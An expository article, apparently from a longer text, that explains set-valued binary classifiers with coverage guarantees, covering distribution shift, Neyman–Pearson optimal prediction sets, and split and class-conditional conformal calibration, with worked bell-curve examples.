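# Set-valued binary classifiers with guaranteed coverage under distribution shift

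## Four possible answers and what coverage promises

A set-valued binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and returns a prediction set for each input, which can be {0}, {1}, both labels or neither. An ordinary, or forced, classifier must return exactly one label, however weak the evidence. The user of a set-valued classifier picks an error level α, say 5%, and thresholds computed from labelled examples ensure that the set omits the true label no more often than that. This coverage guarantee applies to one particular population of inputs and labels. If the population changes between training and use, the guarantee may fail, depending on what changed.

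### One test, four answers

Suppose a laboratory wants to use gene activity to distinguish two kinds of immune cell. Masserano, Shen and colleagues (2024) work through such a case in *Classification under Nuisance Parameters and Generalized Label Shift in Likelihood-Free Inference*, using simulated counts for 100 genes. Label 0 can stand for CD4+ T cells, most of which coordinate the immune response, and label 1 for cytotoxic T cells, which kill infected cells. Types of T cell are hard to tell apart because they share much of their gene activity (*Inference for Clustering*, 2026).

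The classifier runs two checks on each cell, one per label. A label stays in the answer unless the gene counts would be too unusual for a cell of that type.

- {0}: the counts fit a CD4+ cell and are too unusual for a cytotoxic one.
- {1}: the reverse.
- {0,1}: the counts fit both types, so the classifier declines to choose. The laboratory can measure more, or ask an expert.
- The empty answer: the counts fit neither type at the chosen error level. The cell may be of some third kind, though Lei (2016), in *Set-valued Classification with Confidence*, points out that empty answers sometimes fall on highly ambiguous inputs instead.

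A two-label answer means that both classes are still plausible for the cell, not that the cell is a bit of both. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) make this distinction in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, stressing that every case belongs to exactly one class.

A set containing both labels is easy to misread in practice. *Targeted CSF metabolomics and conformal prediction improve diagnostic accuracy of normal pressure hydrocephalus* (Hofling, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2026) used spinal fluid to distinguish normal pressure hydrocephalus, a treatable brain disorder, from Alzheimer's disease and similar conditions. At an error level of 9%, 27 of 35 test patients with hydrocephalus got the correct single label, six got both labels and two got the wrong one. The paper treats the six as probable cases of two diseases at once, because three of the four who had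 a brain biopsy showed Alzheimer's pathology. But 58 of the 80 hydrocephalus patients with biopsies in the whole study (73%) also showed it, so three out of four is about what we would expect from any four of them. It is safer to conclude that the measurements did not settle which label was right. Sometimes the measurements are poor. In *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024), a study with 15 cell types, the cells that received all 15 labels tended to be of lower quality.

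### Two regions of input space

H(x) denotes the prediction set at input x. Two regions of input space define a set-valued classifier: C0, where H(x) includes label 0, and C1, where H(x) includes label 1. H(x) is {0} if x lies only in C0, {1} if x lies only in C1, {0, 1} if x lies in both, and empty if x lies in neither.

| Position of x | Answer |
|---|---|
| in C0 only | {0} |
| in C1 only | {1} |
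| in both (the overlap) | {0,1} |
| in neither (the gap) | empty |

Lei (2014), in *Classification with confidence*, set up the two-class problem in this form, with a coverage level for each region. Lei also required the two regions to fill the whole input space, which rules out empty answers. Sadinle and colleagues dropped that requirement. They argue that a gap between the regions shows the classes are separate enough for the user to set a higher coverage level, and that filling the gap with an arbitrary label hides this.

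In an example from the same paper, the input is a single number that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 for class 0 and at 1 for class 1. To capture 95% of each class, C0 must include everything below 0.645 and C1 everything above −0.645. The two regions overlap between −0.645 and 0.645, where 31% of each class falls. If the user asks for less than about 84% coverage, the overlap disappears and a gap opens. At 80%, for example, C0 ends at −0.16 and C1 starts at 0.16.

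In this example, the classifier never gives both two-label and empty answers at the same setting. Classifiers of this type compute their thresholds separately for each class from held-out examples. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves that the same result holds for any such classifier that ranks all inputs on one score.

### What the promise averages over

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. It has nothing to do with the share of inputs that get a definite answer. Three versions matter, and they differ in what the probability averages over. With X for a random input and Y for its true label:

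- Marginal coverage: P(Y ∈ H(X)) ≥ 1 − α. The average runs over the whole population.
- Class-conditional coverage: P(Y ∈ H(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for y = 0 and for y = 1. Since label y is in the answer exactly when X is in C_y, this is the same as P(X ∈ C_y | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α. The user may also set a different α for each class.
- Input-conditional coverage: P(Y ∈ H(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α at every input x.

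Marginal coverage is an average of the two class-conditional figures, weighted by how common the classes are:

P(Y ∈ H(X)) = P(Y = 0) · P(X ∈ C0 | Y = 0) + P(Y = 1) · P(X ∈ C1 | Y = 1).

If both classes reach 95%, the average does too. The converse fails, and it fails badly when one class is rare. Take the two bell curves again, but let class 0 make up 95% of the population, as Sadinle and colleagues do. Among all rules with 95% marginal coverage, the one with the smallest sets on average gives these expected counts for 1,000 inputs:

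| True class | Inputs | Answer {0} | Answer {1} | Answer {0,1} | Empty | True label in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (common) | 950 | 938 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 938 (98.7%) |
| 1 (rare) | 50 | 30 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 12 (24%) |
| All | 1,000 | 968 | 15 | 0 | 17 | 950 (95%) |

The rule satisfies the coverage guarantee but misses three quarters of the rare class. If class 1 is a disease, the rule gives most sick people the single label "healthy".

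The same thing happens in real data, in a milder form. Vovk trained a spam filter on a standard collection of 4,601 messages and set a single threshold for an error level of 5%. Over 100 runs the average error was 5.08%, but it was 3.35% for ordinary email and 7.74% for spam. Separate thresholds for the two classes changed these error rates to 4.97% and 4.82% respectively, while the share of messages given both labels rose only from 0.86% to 1.68%.

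Class-conditional coverage still averages over the inputs within a class. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25. A 22-year-old patient needs input-conditional coverage, which holds for each input rather than on average.

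### Why no method can promise coverage at every input

If we knew the true probability of each label at each input, input-conditional coverage would be easy to achieve. At an input where label 1 has probability 0.97, the answer {1} has 97% coverage and meets a 95% target. Where label 1 has probability 0.7, neither label alone reaches 95%, so the answer has to be {0,1}.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and there is a hard limit on learning them from data. In *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012; journal version 2014), Lei and Wasserman proved that if a method for numerical outcomes guarantees input-conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its prediction intervals are infinitely long at every input with probability zero. With continuous measurements, that is essentially every input. Vovk proved that in classification, each label must appear in the prediction set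 with probability at least 1 − α at almost all such inputs. With two labels and α = 5%, the set therefore contains at least 1.9 labels on average.

Suppose a method leaves out label 1 more than the allowed 5% of the time on some group of inputs. We can shrink the group until the training data will almost certainly contain no member of it. A second world could be identical to the first except that every input in this small group has true label 1. The training data would look practically the same in both worlds, so the method would still leave out label 1 too often on this group, which would break the guarantee in the second world. A method that must meet the guarantee in every world must therefore include label 1 in its answer almost everywhere, and by the same reasoning label 0 as well.

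The proof assumes that inputs practically never repeat and that the guarantee must hold for every distribution. Relaxing either condition makes useful guarantees possible. If a particular input recurs, a method can calibrate on the accumulated examples of it. Lei and Wasserman divide the input space into cells and guarantee average coverage within each cell. They also show that, if the distribution is smooth enough, coverage at individual inputs approaches the target as the amount of data grows.

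Barber and colleagues tried a different compromise for numerical outcomes, requiring 95% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. No method can do essentially better than giving everybody intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage, which are much wider. The difficulty is that the requirement applies to every possible subgroup of at least that size. Methods can guarantee coverage for a limited list of groups chosen beforehand, such as the two classes.

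### Coverage is worthless without small sets

A classifier that always answers {0,1} has 100% coverage marginally, in each class and at every input, and keeps it under any change of population, but it is useless. A classifier that ignores the input and answers {0,1} with probability 95% and the empty set otherwise is also useless, although it meets a 95% target exactly in all three senses.

*Studying and mitigating the effects of data drifts on ML model performance*, which tests classifiers of chemical toxicity, states the convention that a two-label answer always counts as correct and an empty answer always counts as an error. The paper therefore reports the share of single-label answers alongside the coverage.

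The more common companion to coverage is ambiguity, the expected number of labels in the prediction set. For two classes,

E|H(X)| = P(X ∈ C0) + P(X ∈ C1) = 1 + P(two-label answer) − P(empty answer).

Some work on two classes, including Lei's 2014 paper, uses "ambiguity" to mean only the probability of a two-label answer. If there are no empty answers, this probability is exactly 1 less than the expected size, so the two measures rank classifiers identically. Empty answers can make the rankings differ, because each one lowers the expected size without informing anyone. The rule in the table of counts has an expected size of 0.98, which looks better than the 1 scored by a classifier that always names the one right label.

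Power is the probability that the classifier excludes the wrong label. With the two bell curves and 95% coverage in each class, the power is 64%. In the other 36% of cases, the answer includes the wrong label, mostly alongside the right one.

### When the population changes

All the probabilities above are defined over a distribution of inputs and labels, and in practice there are two. The source distribution supplied the training and calibration data, and the target distribution is where the classifier is used. Users care about coverage on the target but can normally measure it only on the source. What they can infer about the target from the source depends on which part of the distribution stays the same.

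**Label shift** means that the class frequencies p(y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. Physicists who search for gamma rays from space must distinguish them from charged particles called hadrons. Masserano and colleagues train on simulated data with equal numbers of the two, but the sky has 1,000 to 100,000 hadrons for every gamma ray. Marginal coverage depends on the class frequencies. If the rare class in the table of counts grew to half the population, coverage under the same rule would drop from 95% to about 61%.

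**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a diagnostic tool might be calibrated at a general hospital and then used at a clinic for the elderly. The clinic's patients are older, but a patient of a given age with given symptoms is equally likely to have the disease at either site.

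**Generalized label shift** involves a nuisance parameter ν, a condition that affects the inputs and is recorded in training but unobserved in use. Class frequencies and nuisance parameters both change, while p(x | y, ν) stays fixed. In the T-cell test, ν is the batch protocol, which covers the chemicals, equipment, room temperature and technician for a batch of measurements, all of which affect the gene counts. A new hospital may see more cytotoxic cells and favour a different protocol. Cytotoxic cells measured under any given protocol look the same as before, but the mix of protocols has changed, so cytotoxic cells as a whole look different and the condition for label shift fails. The gamma-ray problem is also of this kind, because the simulated particles differ from real ones in their spread of energies as well as in their class frequencies.

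**Unrestricted joint shift** lets every part of the data distribution change. For example, spammers learn to imitate ordinary email while the filter's users change jobs and start to receive different ordinary email. The messages in each class and the proportion of spam both change, and a message that used to be harmless may well be spam now. Without further assumptions, coverage measured on the old messages puts no limit on the error rate for the new ones, unless the filter always answers {0,1}.

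## The smallest sets that meet a coverage target

Many pairs of regions C0 and C1 reach 95% coverage in each class, but some produce far more two-label answers than others. If we know the distribution of inputs and labels exactly, we can work out which pair is best. In practice we have to estimate the distribution, and the exact solution shows that the quantity to estimate is the probability of each label given the input.

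### Two statements of the problem

In 2014 Lei posed the problem as one of avoiding two-label answers. The user sets an error limit for each class, α0 and α1, and the task is to

- minimise P(X ∈ C0 ∩ C1)
- subject to P(X ∉ C0 | Y = 0) ≤ α0 and P(X ∉ C1 | Y = 1) ≤ α1,
- with C0 and C1 together filling the input space.

Sadinle and colleagues keep the two error limits, drop the last condition and minimise the expected number of labels. They also solve a version with a single limit on the total error, P(Y ∉ H(X)) ≤ α. Their results hold for any number of classes.

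With two classes, the two objectives differ only in how they treat empty answers. If the smallest sets are never empty, they also solve Lei's problem. Otherwise, Lei's problem has many equally good solutions, because assigning either label to an input with an empty answer doesn't create a two-label answer.

### Trading one input for another

Suppose the two bell curves from before, centred at −1 and 1, represent equally common classes, with α = 5% for each. One natural way to cover 95% of class 0 is the central interval, from −2.96 to 0.96. The mirror image, from −0.96 to 2.96, covers 95% of class 1. With these regions, 46% of inputs get both labels and 2.5% get none.

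We can improve C0 by adding everything below −2.96 and removing the interval from 0.645 to 0.96. Each piece contains 2.5% of class 0, so coverage stays at 95%, but the removed piece contains 12% of class 1 while the added piece contains almost none. After the corresponding exchange in C1, the share of two-label answers falls from 46% to 31%, and the average number of labels falls from 1.43 to 1.31.

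C0 now consists of the inputs where class 0 is most common relative to class 1, added in order of that ratio until they contain 95% of class 0. No further exchange helps, because swapping any of them for outside inputs with the same amount of class 0 would add more of class 1 than it removes.

### The proof

The general form of this argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 to find the best statistical tests. Let f and g be two non-negative functions of the input. Among all regions C with ∫_C f ≥ 1 − α, we want the one with the smallest ∫_C g. The lemma gives the answer

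C* = {x : f(x) ≥ k·g(x)},

with k > 0 chosen so that ∫_C* f is exactly 1 − α.

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, write out the proof for prediction sets. Let C be any other region that meets the requirement. The inputs that belong to both regions cancel, which leaves the part of C* outside C, written C*\C, and the part of C outside C*, written C\C*. Inside C* we have g ≤ f/k, and outside it g > f/k. Therefore

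∫_C* g − ∫_C g = ∫_C*\C g − ∫_C\C* g
≤ (1/k)·(∫_C*\C f − ∫_C\C* f)
= (1/k)·(∫_C* f − ∫_C f)
≤ 0.

The last step holds because ∫_C* f equals 1 − α and ∫_C f is at least 1 − α. So no region does better than C*. Ding and colleagues also show that any region that does equally well differs from C* only on a set of inputs with probability zero.

To apply the lemma, note that the expected size, P(X ∈ C0) + P(X ∈ C1), has one term for each region, and that each error limit concerns only one of the regions. The problem therefore splits into two, which we can solve separately. For label y, let f be the density of inputs in that class, p(x | y), and let g be the density of inputs in the whole population, p(x). By Bayes' rule,

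f(x)/g(x) = p(x | y)/p(x) = p(y | x)/p(y).

The class frequency p(y) is a constant, so ranking inputs by this ratio is the same as ranking them by p(y | x). The best rule is

H(x) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ t_y},

where the threshold t_y satisfies P(p(y | X) ≥ t_y | Y = y) = 1 − α_y. This is the class-specific theorem of Sadinle and colleagues.

To meet a single limit on the total error, we apply the lemma to input-label pairs. Here f is the joint density p(x, y), and g is still p(x). Their ratio is p(y | x), so the best rule uses one threshold t for both labels.

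Both results assume that some threshold gives exactly the required coverage. With discrete inputs there may be no such threshold, because many inputs can share the same value of p(y | x). Including label y for all of them overshoots the target and excluding it for all of them undershoots, so the optimal rule decides at random whether to include y when p(y | x) equals the threshold.

Sadinle and colleagues prove that the class-specific rule has a second optimal property: it minimises the probability of wrongly including each label, for all labels at once. There is therefore no trade-off between excluding 0 when the true label is 1 and excluding 1 when the true label is 0. Because coverage fixes how often the true label appears in the set, excluding more wrong labels is the only way to make the sets smaller.

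Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016), in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, proved equivalent theorems for conformal prediction, a family of methods that build prediction sets by ranking examples. They also compared two measures, average set size and the share of sets with more than one label. With two labels, ranking by p(y | x) is optimal by both, whether the coverage target applies overall or to each class.

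With three labels, minimizing the average set size can conflict with minimizing the share of answers that have more than one label, as one of their examples shows. Suppose every input is the same, the labels have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the target is 80% coverage. Choosing labels in order of probability always gives the two most likely labels, so the average size is 2 and every answer has more than one label. Another rule always includes the most likely label and adds both of the others 60% of the time. It also has 80% coverage, and only 60% of its answers have more than one label, but its average size is 2.2. The choice of objective therefore matters less for binary classifiers than for others.

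### The thresholds in the balanced example

For the two equally common bell curves, Bayes' rule gives

p(1 | x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)),

which rises steadily with x. A threshold on the probability is therefore a cut-off on x, and coverage fixes where it lies. The cut-off for label 0 is −1 + 1.645 = 0.645, because a bell curve has 5% of its mass more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. By symmetry, the cut-off for label 1 is −0.645. The probability of label 1 at x = −0.645 is 0.216, and so is the probability of label 0 at x = 0.645. Both thresholds are therefore 0.216.

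The threshold is far from 5% because the 5% error level is the share of a class that lies beyond the cut-off, whereas the threshold is the probability of the label at the cut-off. Removing a label whenever its probability fell below 5% would be a different, more cautious rule.

| True class | Answer {0} | Answer {0,1} | Answer {1} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.9% | 31.1% | 5% |
| 1 | 5% | 31.1% | 63.9% |

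No answer is empty here, because the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1 and so cannot both be below 0.216. In general, the rule never gives an empty answer if the two thresholds add up to at most 1.

### One threshold or one per class

The choice between a total limit and a limit for each class makes little difference when the classes are equally common and mirror each other. When class 0 makes up 95% of the population, as in the earlier table of counts, a total limit lets the rule miss most of class 1. The thresholds show why. The probability of label 1 is now

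p(1 | x) = 1/(1 + 19·e^(−2x)),

because there are 19 members of class 0 for every member of class 1. For 95% total coverage, the single threshold works out at 0.615. Label 1 reaches that probability only at x = 1.71, well above the centre of its own class. If class 0 grew to 99% of the population, coverage of class 1 would drop from 24% to about 0.2%.

With a limit for each class, the cut-offs return to 0.645 and −0.645, as in the balanced case, because they depend only on the two bell curves and not on the class frequencies. The probability thresholds do change, and they move far apart. The answer includes label 1 when its probability is at least 1.4%, and label 0 when its probability is at least 84%.

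Ding and colleagues work on plant identification, where some datasets have more than a thousand species and only a handful of photographs for many of them. Guaranteeing coverage for every species makes the sets very large, so as a compromise they consider the plain average of the class coverages, in which a rare species counts as much as a common one. By the lemma, the smallest sets for a given average come from a single threshold on p(y | x)/p(y). The table gives the results of all three rules for the two bell curves with 95% of cases in class 0.

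| | 95% coverage overall | 95% on average over the classes | 95% in each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for label 0 | 0.615 | 0.510 | 0.840 |
| Threshold for label 1 | 0.615 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| Label 0 in the answer | x ≤ 1.24 | x ≤ 1.45 | x ≤ 0.645 |
| Label 1 in the answer | x ≥ 1.71 | x ≥ −0.32 | x ≥ −0.645 |
| Coverage of class 0 | 98.7% | 99.3% | 95% |
| Coverage of class 1 | 24% | 90.7% | 95% |
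| Two-label answers | 0% | 26% | 31% |
| Expected size | 0.98 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| Share of {1} answers that are wrong | 21% | 29% | 60% |

Protecting the rare class by requiring 95% coverage in each class raises the average number of labels from 0.98 to 1.31. It also makes most {1} answers wrong, a problem that can't be seen from coverage or set size. Out of 10,000 inputs, the rule gives the answer {1} to 794, and 475 of these belong to class 0. That is only 5% of class 0, but class 0 is so large that these errors outnumber the correct {1} answers. If class 1 is a disease, a doctor who reads {1} as a diagnosis will be wrong more often than right. The rule is still useful for screening, because it wrongly gives the answer {0} to only 5% of the sick.

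### Classification as two tests

Each answer comes from two hypothesis tests, one per label, and the prediction set contains every label whose test does not reject it. Under the class-specific rule, the test for label 0 rejects that label when the input is too unusual for class 0 compared with class 1, and the test for label 1 makes the opposite comparison.

A test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it rejects a true hypothesis, which here means leaving out the true label. Its power is the probability that it rejects a false hypothesis, which here means leaving out a wrong label. The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the most powerful test at a given false-alarm rate, and that test yields the smallest prediction set. Wang and Qiao (2018), in *Learning Confidence Sets using Support Vector Machines*, therefore describe the task as a two-sided form of Neyman–Pearson classification, which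 usually limits the error rate in one class and minimises it in the other.

Running both tests at the 5% level gives an overall error rate of 5%. Each input has only one true label, so only one of the two hypotheses is true and only its test can raise a false alarm. Statisticians normally make each test stricter when they run two, because the second test raises the chance of at least one false alarm, but that correction is unnecessary here.

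A p-value shows how close each test comes to rejecting. In the bell-curve example, the p-value for label 0 is the share of class 0 at or above x, and the p-value for label 1 is the share of class 1 at or below x. A label stays in the answer if its p-value is at least 0.05.

| Input x | p-value, label 0 | p-value, label 1 | Answer | p(1 given x), classes equal | p(1 given x), class 1 at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
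| −2 | 0.841 | 0.001 | {0} | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| −0.5 | 0.309 | 0.067 | {0,1} | 0.269 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.097 | 0.242 | {0,1} | 0.646 | 0.088 |
| 1.2 | 0.014 | 0.579 | {1} | 0.917 | 0.367 |

The p-values and the answers are the same for both populations, although the probabilities in the last two columns differ widely. At x = 1.2 the answer is {1} even when class 1 is rare and label 0 is more likely. The test rejects label 0 because only a small fraction of class 0 has such a high value, and the size of class 0 doesn't affect the result.

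An ordinary classifier that estimates probabilities is enough to build the tests. Masserano and colleagues divide the odds of label y given the input x by the odds of y in the training population. With two classes and no nuisance parameters, this quotient equals the ratio of the two class densities at x, so ranking inputs by it gives the most powerful test. Ranking them by the estimated probability of y produces the same order, so the test is the same.

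Total coverage corresponds to a single test on the pair of input and label. Vovk and colleagues test the hypothesis that the pair came from the population against the alternative that the input is genuine but its label was picked uniformly at random. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) generalises this to other kinds of outcome and other measures of size. It proves that every prediction set is equivalent to a test, and that the set has the smallest expected size if and only if the test is most powerful against an alternative of this kind. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) drops the assumption that the distribution is known. It uses Neyman–Pearson theory to look for the most efficient sets among methods whose coverage holds for every distribution in which the order of the examples carries no information.

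A user who acts only on single-label answers may want to limit the errors among those answers, which coverage does not do. In the balanced example, 5% of class 0 gets the answer {1} and 63.9% gets {0}, so the error rate among members of class 0 with a single-label answer is 5/68.9, or 7.3%. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) limits this rate in each class and minimises the share of inputs left undecided. Its best rule also uses two cut-offs on the ratio of the class densities, but they lie further apart. Lowering the rate to 5% in both classes moves the cut-offs to −0.91 and 0.91 and raises the share of undecided inputs from 31% to 43%.

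## Setting the thresholds from data

The best thresholds depend on the true distribution, which nobody knows. Split conformal calibration sets the thresholds using labelled examples held out from training. Its coverage guarantee holds for any number of these examples and any model, however poor. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2002 as a version of conformal prediction that needs less computation. Vovk, Gammerman and others had begun to develop conformal prediction in the late 1990s.

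### Split conformal calibration

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the procedure in its general form:

1. Divide the labelled examples at random into a training set and a calibration set of n examples.
2. Train a model on the training set and use it to define a score s(x, y), which is high when label y fits input x badly. One choice is 1 minus the model's probability for y.
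3. Compute the score of each calibration example with its true label.
4. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite.
5. For a new input x, return every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

The calibration examples must be separate from the training examples because a model usually fits those better than new ones. Thresholds based on training scores would be too strict, and the sets would miss the true label too often.

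The n + 1 in step 4 corrects for a smaller bias. With 20 calibration examples and α = 5%, a threshold that excludes exactly one of them has a 5% error rate on the calibration set but covers only 19/21 of new examples on average, or 90.5%. The formula gives k = 20, so the threshold is the largest score and the average coverage is 20/21, or 95.2%.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable.

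Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new example with its true label. The model and the score function are already fixed, so the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. For now, assume that no two scores are equal.

The prediction set contains the true label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so

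P(Y ∈ H(X)) = k/(n + 1).

Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, it follows that

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ H(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Ties can only raise the coverage, so the lower bound always holds but the upper bound may fail. For example, if a model gives every input a probability of 0.5 for each label, all the scores are equal and every answer is {0,1}. Breaking ties at random restores the upper bound.

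The proof doesn't rely on the model's quality, so a poor model still gives 95% coverage, but with larger sets. However, the score function must not depend on the calibration data. If the user compares two models on the calibration set and keeps the better one, the guarantee no longer applies, because the choice favours a model that happens to suit those examples.

Exchangeability also fails when new inputs come from a different population. Weighted calibration can correct for some known changes. If the change is unknown, the user needs labelled examples from the new population to check the coverage.

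The same procedure can be written as a test. The conformal p-value of label y is

(1 + the number of calibration scores that are at least s(x, y))/(n + 1),

and the set contains y when this is greater than α. In the bell-curve example, we could compute p-values because we knew the distribution of each class. Here the calibration examples stand in for the distribution.

Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for training. Full conformal prediction avoids this by training on everything, including the new input. With two labels, it fits the model twice for every new input, once with the input labelled 0 and once labelled 1. It has the same lower bound on average coverage as the split method, as long as the score function ignores the order of the examples, but its coverage can vary more between training sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score function for which a fraction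 of training sets close to α produces classifiers with zero coverage. Split calibration rules out this kind of failure when the examples are independent.

### One threshold per class

A single threshold guarantees only marginal coverage. For class-conditional coverage, we calibrate each class separately. If the calibration set contains n_y examples of class y, the threshold q_y is the ⌈(n_y + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of their scores. The answer includes label y when s(x, y) ≤ q_y. We don't need to know the class of the new input, because we check each label against its own threshold.

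The proof is the same as before, applied within a class. If the new example belongs to class y, it is exchangeable with the n_y calibration examples of that class. Without ties, this gives

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ H(X) | Y = y) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n_y + 1).

This is a special case of Mondrian conformal prediction, which divides examples into groups and calibrates each group separately. Vovk and colleagues introduced the method in 2003, according to the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020). The groups can depend on the input as well as the label, so a hospital could guarantee 95% coverage separately for sick women, healthy women, sick men and healthy men. Each extra division leaves fewer calibration examples per group.

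The thresholds can be calibrated separately because coverage of one class doesn't depend on the threshold for the other. *SCRIB* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) instead limits each class's error rate among single-label answers, as Rava and Gang do. Whether an answer has one label depends on both thresholds, so the method has to choose them together. It uses validation data to search for thresholds that minimise ambiguity plus a penalty for exceeding the error limits.

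### How many examples a class needs

Suppose we have 19 calibration examples of class 1 and α = 5%. Then k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.83, the model gave that example's true label a probability of 0.17, so the answer will include label 1 whenever its probability is at least 0.17.

With 18 examples, 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, so the threshold should be the nineteenth score. There are only 18 scores, so the threshold is infinite and every answer includes label 1. The p-values give the same result. With 18 examples the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, which is slightly too high to reject a label, while with 19 examples it is 1/20, which is just low enough.

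A class's threshold is finite only if the class has at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples, where α is the error level. This minimum is 9 examples for an error level of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. If a class makes up 5% of the population, we need 380 random examples on average to get 19 from that class.

When only class 1 has too few examples, the classifier can still output {1} or {0,1}, but never {0}. If class 1 is a disease, the classifier can't rule out the disease for any patient.

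The coverage guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new inputs, so the classifier from any particular calibration set may have coverage above or below the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1) if the examples are independent, there are no ties and (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number. Its mean is 1 − α and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). The table gives results for one class at α = 5%, including sample sizes where rounding changes the first parameter.

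| Calibration examples in the class | Threshold | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | infinite | 100% | 0% |
| 19 | largest score | 95% | 13.5% |
| 38 | largest score | 97.4% | 1.8% |
| 39 | second-largest score | 95% | 8.8% |
| 199 | tenth-largest score | 95% | 0.4% |

Nineteen examples are therefore enough for the guarantee but not for much confidence in a particular classifier. A user who wants that confidence can calibrate at a stricter level. For example, if we use the largest of 59 scores as the threshold, the chance that coverage is below 95% is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

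### The plain probability score

The score from step 2 is 1 minus the estimated probability of the label. It produces sets of the same form as those that are optimal when the probabilities are known. Sadinle and colleagues use it with split calibration, for both total and class-specific coverage. Expressed as a probability, the threshold for label y is the ⌊(n_y + 1)α⌋-th smallest probability that the model assigns to y among the n_y calibration examples of that class (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down). With 199 examples and α = 5%, the threshold is the tenth smallest probability.

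These sets provably approach the optimal ones as the data grow, provided that the probability estimates become accurate everywhere and the probabilities behave regularly near the threshold. The discrepancy comes partly from errors in the estimated probabilities and partly from errors in the thresholds, which contribute a term of order √(log n/n).

With two labels and a threshold for each class, only the order of the probabilities matters. Pushing all the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing their order leaves the prediction sets unchanged after calibration. With a single threshold, the values also matter, because calibration puts the scores of both classes in one list.

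### The adaptive score

The plain score can leave coverage uneven across inputs. In the balanced bell-curve example, the threshold is 0.216, so an input whose likelier label has a probability of 0.80 gets only that label, which is wrong for 20% of such inputs. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) introduced an adaptive score to even out the coverage, usually called APS for "adaptive prediction sets".

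APS ranks the labels from most to least likely. The score of label y is the total probability of the labels above it, plus a random fraction u of its own probability, where u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 for each input. With two labels, let p be the probability of the likelier one. The scores are

- u·p for the likelier label,
- p + u·(1 − p) for the other.

Suppose the model's probabilities are correct, and let p be the probability of the likelier label at a given input. With probability p, that label is the true one, and its score is spread evenly between 0 and p. Otherwise, the other label is true, and its score is spread evenly between p and 1. The true label's score is therefore uniform between 0 and 1 whatever p is, so the threshold for 95% coverage is about 0.95 and coverage is 95% at every input.

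| Probability of the likelier label | Answer with the plain score | Coverage | Answer with APS | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | both labels | 100% | both labels 87.5% of the time, otherwise the likelier label | 95% |
| 0.80 | the likelier label | 80% | both labels 75% of the time, otherwise the likelier label | 95% |
| 0.97 | the likelier label | 97% | the likelier label 97.9% of the time, otherwise empty | 95% |

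However, APS returns larger sets. Over the whole balanced example, it returns both labels for 45% of inputs, compared with 31% for the plain score, and its average set size is 1.44 instead of 1.31. It also returns an empty set for about 1% of inputs, all of which the model classifies with high confidence. Because the sets are partly random, two patients with identical measurements can get different ones.

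With estimated probabilities, APS guarantees only marginal coverage. Coverage at individual inputs can only be approximate, given the impossibility results for input-conditional coverage. Calibrating APS separately for each class also guarantees class-conditional coverage, because the proof of that guarantee works for any score.

Removing the random fraction causes trouble with two labels, because each label's score then includes all of its own probability and the less likely label always scores 1. When the more likely label is wrong for clearly more than 5% of inputs, the threshold becomes 1 and every answer is {0,1}. When it is wrong for clearly less than 5%, the threshold is below 1, so the less likely label never appears and the inputs with the most confident predictions get empty answers.

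If the score leaves out the label's own probability instead, the more likely label scores 0 and the other scores p. This gives the same answers as the plain score with a single threshold, except that none are empty. APS without randomness therefore offers little to a binary classifier.

### A support vector machine with two boundaries

The classifiers described so far were trained without regard to two-label answers, but Wang and Qiao train one specifically to avoid them. They argue that estimating probabilities can be harder than classifying, especially with many input variables, and they adapt the support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a wide margin between the classes.

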